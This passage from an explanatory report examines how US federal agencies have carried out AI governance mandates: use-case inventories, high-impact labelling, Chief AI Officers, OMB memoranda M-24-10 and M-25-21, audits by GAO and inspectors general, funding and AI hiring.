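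In the newer inventories, agencies must report much more about systems that could seriously affect people. In 2024 they had to label uses that affected people's rights or safety. In 2025 OMB replaced those labels with "high-impact", which applies when AI is the principal basis for a decision or action with serious effects. Agencies must report how they test and monitor such systems, and whether people can appeal.

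Most of that information is missing. Brookings found that more than 85 percent of the high-impact systems in operation lacked at least some of it. AI Analytics looked at all 445 high-impact entries, including those not yet in operation, and found that 318 contained nothing about testing before deployment and 318 contained nothing about monitoring. Only 16 reported an established appeal process, and another 78 reported one in progress. An agency may have done the work and left the field blank, but the public cannot check.

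The Department of Veterans Affairs accounts for 215 of the 445. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that the department had described its protections for veterans in more detail in 2024. She said it might still be applying them without reporting them. The department's list grew from 229 to 367 entries, but its disclosure got worse.

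Agencies also decide for themselves which systems are high-impact, and they disagree about the test. Immigration and Customs Enforcement marked systems as not high-impact when AI output was not the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection, in the same department, marked systems as high-impact even when it noted that AI was not the sole basis for the decision. Across the government, agencies presumed 110 uses to be high-impact and then decided that they were not.

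Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that 32 had lost their higher-risk status, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. Another 175 kept that status after the rules changed. The 32 changes matter because the extra reporting doesn't apply to uses without higher-risk status.

### Auditors compare inventories with agencies' own records

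Outsiders can see when an entry has a blank field, but finding a system that an agency never listed usually takes an auditor with access to internal records. GAO (2026) reported in March that the IRS inventory did not include all of the agency's uses of AI. It recommended quality checks on entries and clearer internal instructions, and the IRS agreed. GAO also published details of 57 IRS uses that were suitable for release.

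The Agriculture Department's inspector general examined 82 AI uses and found that 73 lacked formal authorisation to operate and were missing from the department's cybersecurity records, ExecutiveGov reported in May 2026. The department's technology office accepted the finding and all four recommendations, according to USDA OIG (2026).

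## Why did agencies fall short, and did the proposed remedies work?

The authors blamed a shortage of expertise, staff and senior leadership, made worse by vague instructions. The evidence is stronger for vague instructions than for a shortage. In 2024 the White House issued clearer instructions and told each agency to put a named official in charge, and most large agencies then published the required plans. But few agencies asked for much money to do the work, and the number of advertised AI jobs fell after 2024.

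### The authors' explanation

Lawrence and colleagues argue that most agencies lacked the technical experts and committed leaders they needed to carry out AI policy. Competition for experts is part of the problem. The authors cite an estimate that in 2020, 60 percent of new machine learning PhDs went into industry, 24 percent into academia, and less than 2 percent into government.

They also draw on political science. Huber's work on bureaucracies suggests that superiors find it hard to punish failure when subordinates lack the means to succeed. Research on front-line officials has found that policies fail more often from lack of capacity than from ideological opposition.

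Vague instructions added to the work, because officials had to decide whether the order covered their agency and which of its software counted as AI before they could start on a plan or an inventory. Cui and his co-authors accept that "agency" has no single correct definition, but they fault the orders for not attempting one, which left lower-level offices to work it out. Later evidence supports their criticism, since auditors confirmed that the White House never told agencies which of them had to produce an Agency AI Plan.

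### Inability or low priority?

The shortage is harder to establish, because a missing document looks the same whether an agency was unable to comply or had other priorities. Lawrence and colleagues say they cannot rule out other explanations, and they name several:

- Agencies have many tasks and answer to several superiors, so they may neglect duties that nobody enforces.
- Staff may ignore work that seems marginal to their agency's mission.
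- Officials may put less effort into an order they expect the next president to drop. President Trump signed the Trustworthy AI Order a month after losing the 2020 election.
- Disclosure may help an agency ask for money. The long list of AI uses from the government's weather and ocean agency may have helped show the public why it needed funding for AI, which it later received.

The change of president can explain only some of the failures. It could account for the missing Agency AI Plans, because OMB told agencies how to write them two weeks after the election. But it doesn't explain why officials missed all four deadlines in the AI in Government Act, because a statute stays in force when the president changes.

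Low priority fits more of the evidence than a lack of expertise does. An agency with no AI could have posted a one-sentence notice, which takes no technical expertise. Several agencies posted inventories or notices within months of the white paper, too soon to have hired many specialists. All but one of these were CFO Act agencies, whose finances OMB oversees more closely, and the authors take this as a sign that senior leadership matters. If they are right, pressure from above led agencies to use staff they already had.

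Cui and his coauthors define capacity to include committed leadership as well as expertise and staff, which blurs the distinction between a lack of commitment and a lack of resources. If leaders have enough staff but assign them to other work, more money would not necessarily help, but firm deadlines and pressure from the White House might. An agency where nobody understands AI needs money and recruits.

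### Three recommendations

The 2022 white paper held back from detailed recommendations. In the conference paper, Lawrence and colleagues made three:

- Central instructions should specify which agencies and sub-agencies must comply, which uses of AI count, and how to interpret an agency's silence.
- Congress should fund technical expertise, "if bureaucratic capacity is to blame".
- Senior officials in the White House and the agencies should take charge, and should treat the requirements as a chance to plan rather than as boxes to tick.

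### Congress takes up the call for leadership

Ho brought the findings to Congress before the conference paper came out. In May 2023, he told a Senate committee that recruiting technical talent was the biggest obstacle to the government's adoption and regulation of AI (Ho, 2023, *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector*). He described a Stanford doctoral student who gave up on government work because an agency had decades-old software and lacked advanced computing.

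Ho urged Congress to empower Chief AI Officers, senior officials who would be responsible for AI in each agency. The model was an earlier law that required agencies to appoint officials for data and evaluation. Ho credited the proposal to the National AI Advisory Committee, on which he sat, so the Stanford study was not its only source.

Two months later the committee's chairman, Senator Gary Peters, introduced the *AI Leadership To Enable Accountable Deployment Act* (U.S. Senate, 2023), known as the AI LEAD Act. The bill would have required every agency to appoint a Chief AI Officer and write an AI strategy. At CFO Act agencies, the officer would have had to be a senior executive and work with a governance board of other senior officials. The committee approved the bill on 26 July 2023, according to AIP's *AI Leadership To Enable Accountable Deployment (LEAD) Act*.

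A later version, the U.S. Congress' *AI LEAD Act* (2024), would have made agencies tell Congress what other jobs their Chief AI Officers held. GAO would have had two years to report on whether the officers were effective. The bill provided no money, so it took up the authors' call for leadership but not for funding.

In December 2023, after President Biden had issued his order on AI, Ho (2023), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, told a House subcommittee that the executive branch could not fully achieve the order's goals without Congress. He asked for resources and talent, but also warned against red tape. OMB's draft guidance proposed letting people opt out of AI in favour of human review. Ho pointed out that the Postal Service uses AI to read handwritten zip codes, so an opt-out would mean hiring thousands of people to read digits.

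Congress did not pass the AI LEAD Act. In April 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte revived its main provisions as part of the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026). An unrelated bill with the same short name, described in BillTrack50's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), concerns liability for AI products.

### OMB's 2024 memorandum

OMB put much of the plan into effect without waiting for Congress. In March 2024 it issued a memorandum known as M-24-10, which carried out part of the Biden order and supplied guidance that the AI in Government Act had required by October 2021. It gave agencies three main organisational duties:

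- Each agency had to name a Chief AI Officer within 60 days. Agencies could add the role to an existing official's job if that person had significant expertise in AI.
- CFO Act agencies had to set up AI governance boards by the same deadline.
- Each agency had to publish a Compliance Plan within 180 days, or a written determination that it neither used nor expected to use AI covered by the memorandum.

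An agency with no AI now had to say so in a written determination, which dealt with one of the complaints Cui and his co-authors had made. OMB gave agencies a template, as it had for the Agency AI Plans, but still did not specify whether a sub-agency needed its own plan, one of the gaps they had found in the earlier instructions. The Treasury complained in its plan that federal definitions of AI kept changing.

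In *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025) checked what agencies had done by 20 October 2024, less than four weeks after the plans were due. Ho was a co-author of this follow-up, but Cui was not. Of 35 large agencies, 30 had published a Compliance Plan or a determination. These were all 24 CFO Act agencies and six of the 11 other independent agencies with at least 1,000 employees. Only 22 of the 30 had met the deadline.

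### Why 12 and 86 percent are not comparable

Wang and colleagues describe the 86 percent of large agencies that published in 2024 as a significant improvement on the 12 percent of agencies that had published Agency AI Plans by late 2022. But the two figures measure compliance with different duties by different sets of agencies.

| | Agency AI Plans | Compliance Plans |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Regulating AI outside government | The agency's own use of AI |
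| Agencies counted | 41, including 19 independent regulators | 35 large agencies |
| Time of check | 18 months after the deadline | Under four weeks after the deadline |
| Published | 5 (12%) | 30 (86%) |

The 2024 figure depends heavily on which agencies are counted. Of the 266 agencies and sub-agencies in the follow-up, only 55 (21 percent) had published anything, and 13 of the 55 documents were declarations of no planned AI use. The 21 percent figure understates compliance because many sub-agencies relied on their parent agency's plan. Grouping sub-agencies with their parents gives a rate of 55 out of 86, or 64 percent.

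Tobin-Miyaji (2024) gave a less favourable assessment in *Federal Agencies Largely Miss the Mark on Documenting AI Compliance Plans*, written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group. She found that only about half of agencies had complied, and that the published plans contained too little information about the AI systems in use and how they might affect people's rights and safety.

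Comparing the same agencies at both dates is fairer. Only three of the 15 cabinet departments had published an Agency AI Plan by November 2022, while all 15 had published a Compliance Plan by October 2024. The duties still differ, and an agency may find it easier to describe its own use of AI than to work out its legal powers over other people's use. The AI use-case inventory is closer in subject to the Compliance Plan, and 17 of the 22 CFO Act agencies covered by the order had dealt with it by late 2022. From that starting point, the rise to full publication in 2024 is real but much smaller than the jump from 12 to 86 percent.

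The improvement suggests that low priority and poor instructions explain much of the earlier failure to publish, since large agencies could evidently produce such documents when their superiors insisted. Agencies hired some AI specialists between 2022 and 2024, but the larger changes were a requirement that every agency publish either a plan or a written determination, a named official in charge, and close attention from the White House. GAO also found that officials had fully carried out all 13 of the management and staffing tasks it examined, which were due in March 2024 under the Biden order.

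Carrying out the plans is a harder test of agencies' capacity. Wang and colleagues report that 28 of the 42 agencies with full plans identified barriers to responsible use of AI, most commonly shortages of money, skilled staff and computing infrastructure. The Commerce Department called AI governance "broadly unfunded". Agencies have an interest in telling OMB that they need more money, but the gaps in the plans are consistent with the complaint. Only 14 of the 42 described safeguards for generative AI, and nine explained how they applied them.

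### Chief AI Officers with other jobs

By October 2024, 80 of the 266 agencies had publicly named a Chief AI Officer, including 33 of the 35 large ones. Others may have named one and told OMB without announcing it.

Of the 80 Chief AI Officers, 71 (89 percent) held another senior post, most often as chief information officer. The Justice Department was the only agency to appoint someone from outside government, a professor of computer science and public affairs. Just over half of the officers had worked in technology outside government, but only a minority of those had worked on AI. One officer told Wang and colleagues that even the council of Chief AI Officers knew too little about AI.

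Officers disagreed about whether having a second job was a problem. Some said that an insider already knew the agency's systems and could meet a short deadline, and that a small agency might not have enough work for a full-time officer. Officers at larger agencies saw benefits in a dedicated post because answering Congress, auditors and the press took so much time. Wang and colleagues warn that short deadlines and a narrow focus on compliance could produce "compliance theater", in which officials follow the rules without leading anything. In their 2023 paper, Cui and his coauthors had wanted agencies to avoid this.

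### Little money for the new duties

The call for funding had the least visible effect. According to Wang and colleagues, 65 percent of the 266 agencies did not specifically request money for AI in their budget proposals for fiscal year 2025. Of the 94 agencies that did discuss AI, 34 either folded it into broader technology spending or gave no amount. Only 60 agencies, or 23 percent of the total, had a separate budget line for it.

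The Defense Department asked for $435 million for its chief digital and AI office. Other agencies that requested money for their Chief AI Officers' operations asked for an average of $270,000, roughly the cost of one senior employee. Only 20 agencies asked for staff to support these officers, and none outside Defense asked for more than nine staff.

These figures are weak evidence that agencies were unwilling to pay. Brookings notes that federal budgeting starts a year and a half before the fiscal year, so planning for 2025 began around the spring of 2023, before the Biden order and well before M-24-10. The figures do show that the new duties came with little funding.

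Agencies could also apply to the Technology Modernization Fund, a shared source of money for updating government technology. It supported $51 million in AI-related projects after a call for proposals in 2024. Agencies are generally expected to repay the fund, which may deter them from applying. The fund's authorisation also lapsed for two months before Congress renewed it.

### The 2025 replacement

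President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025, but most of the governance requirements for agencies remained. In April, OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, the Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). Agencies still needed Chief AI Officers, Compliance Plans and inventories, and CFO Act agencies still needed governance boards. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) found the continuity more notable than the changes.

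The main changes were these:

- CFO Act agencies also had to publish AI strategies within 180 days, explaining how they would remove barriers to using AI.
- Outside the CFO Act agencies, the minimum rank for a Chief AI Officer fell by one grade, from GS-15 to GS-14 on the civil service pay scale.
- When OMB introduced the "high-impact" label, it dropped some uses from the list of examples, including ones involving election infrastructure and copying a person's likeness without consent.
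- Agencies had until April 2026, instead of December 2024, to apply the required safeguards to their riskiest systems or stop using them.
- Agencies had to publish summaries of any waivers from the safeguards.

The required safeguards include human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. They do not include a general right to opt out of AI, an idea Ho had criticised.

Early compliance looked similar to the previous year's. The new Compliance Plans were due by 30 September 2025, and FedScoop initially found about 20 plans and 14 strategies across 22 agencies. Its first search for the 2024 plans had found 22, and it reported that OMB would not say how many agencies had met the 2024 deadline.

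Some of the new plans give officials substantial formal power. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, the Chief AI Officer can suspend or end any AI use that lacks the minimum safeguards, the National Law Review reported. The department's 2025 inventory describes a period before the April 2026 deadline for those safeguards, so its blanks don't show whether the department met the deadline.

Agencies' compliance has also become harder to check in one respect. AI.gov used to list agencies' Chief AI Officers, Compliance Plans and inventories in one place. Brookings found that by April 2026 the site had replaced that catalogue with speeches, executive actions and articles. Anyone repeating the Stanford studies would again have to search agency by agency, a process the Stanford researchers criticised in 2022.

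### Fewer openings for AI specialists

Federal AI hiring grew before it shrank. According to Brookings, federal job listings that mentioned AI skills rose from 184 in 2021 to 318 in 2024, when they made up about 8 percent of technical listings. The Biden administration expected its recruitment drive to bring in about 250 people by summer 2024 and planned to hire 500 more over the following year.

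Then the Trump administration cut the federal workforce. From the start of 2025 to April 2026, the government posted only 160 listings for full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise. That is about half the 2024 figure, despite covering a longer period, though the two counts may use slightly different definitions. Many of the specialists hired in 2024 were still on probation when the cuts began, which made them easier to dismiss. Nobody has published a count of how many left.

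The administration has since created the US Tech Force, which brings in technologists for two years. Brookings argues that such programs work best alongside permanent staff who know the agency. Agencies also need permanent experts to supervise contractors, who helped develop 72 percent of the fully operational AI systems for which agencies reported who did the development.
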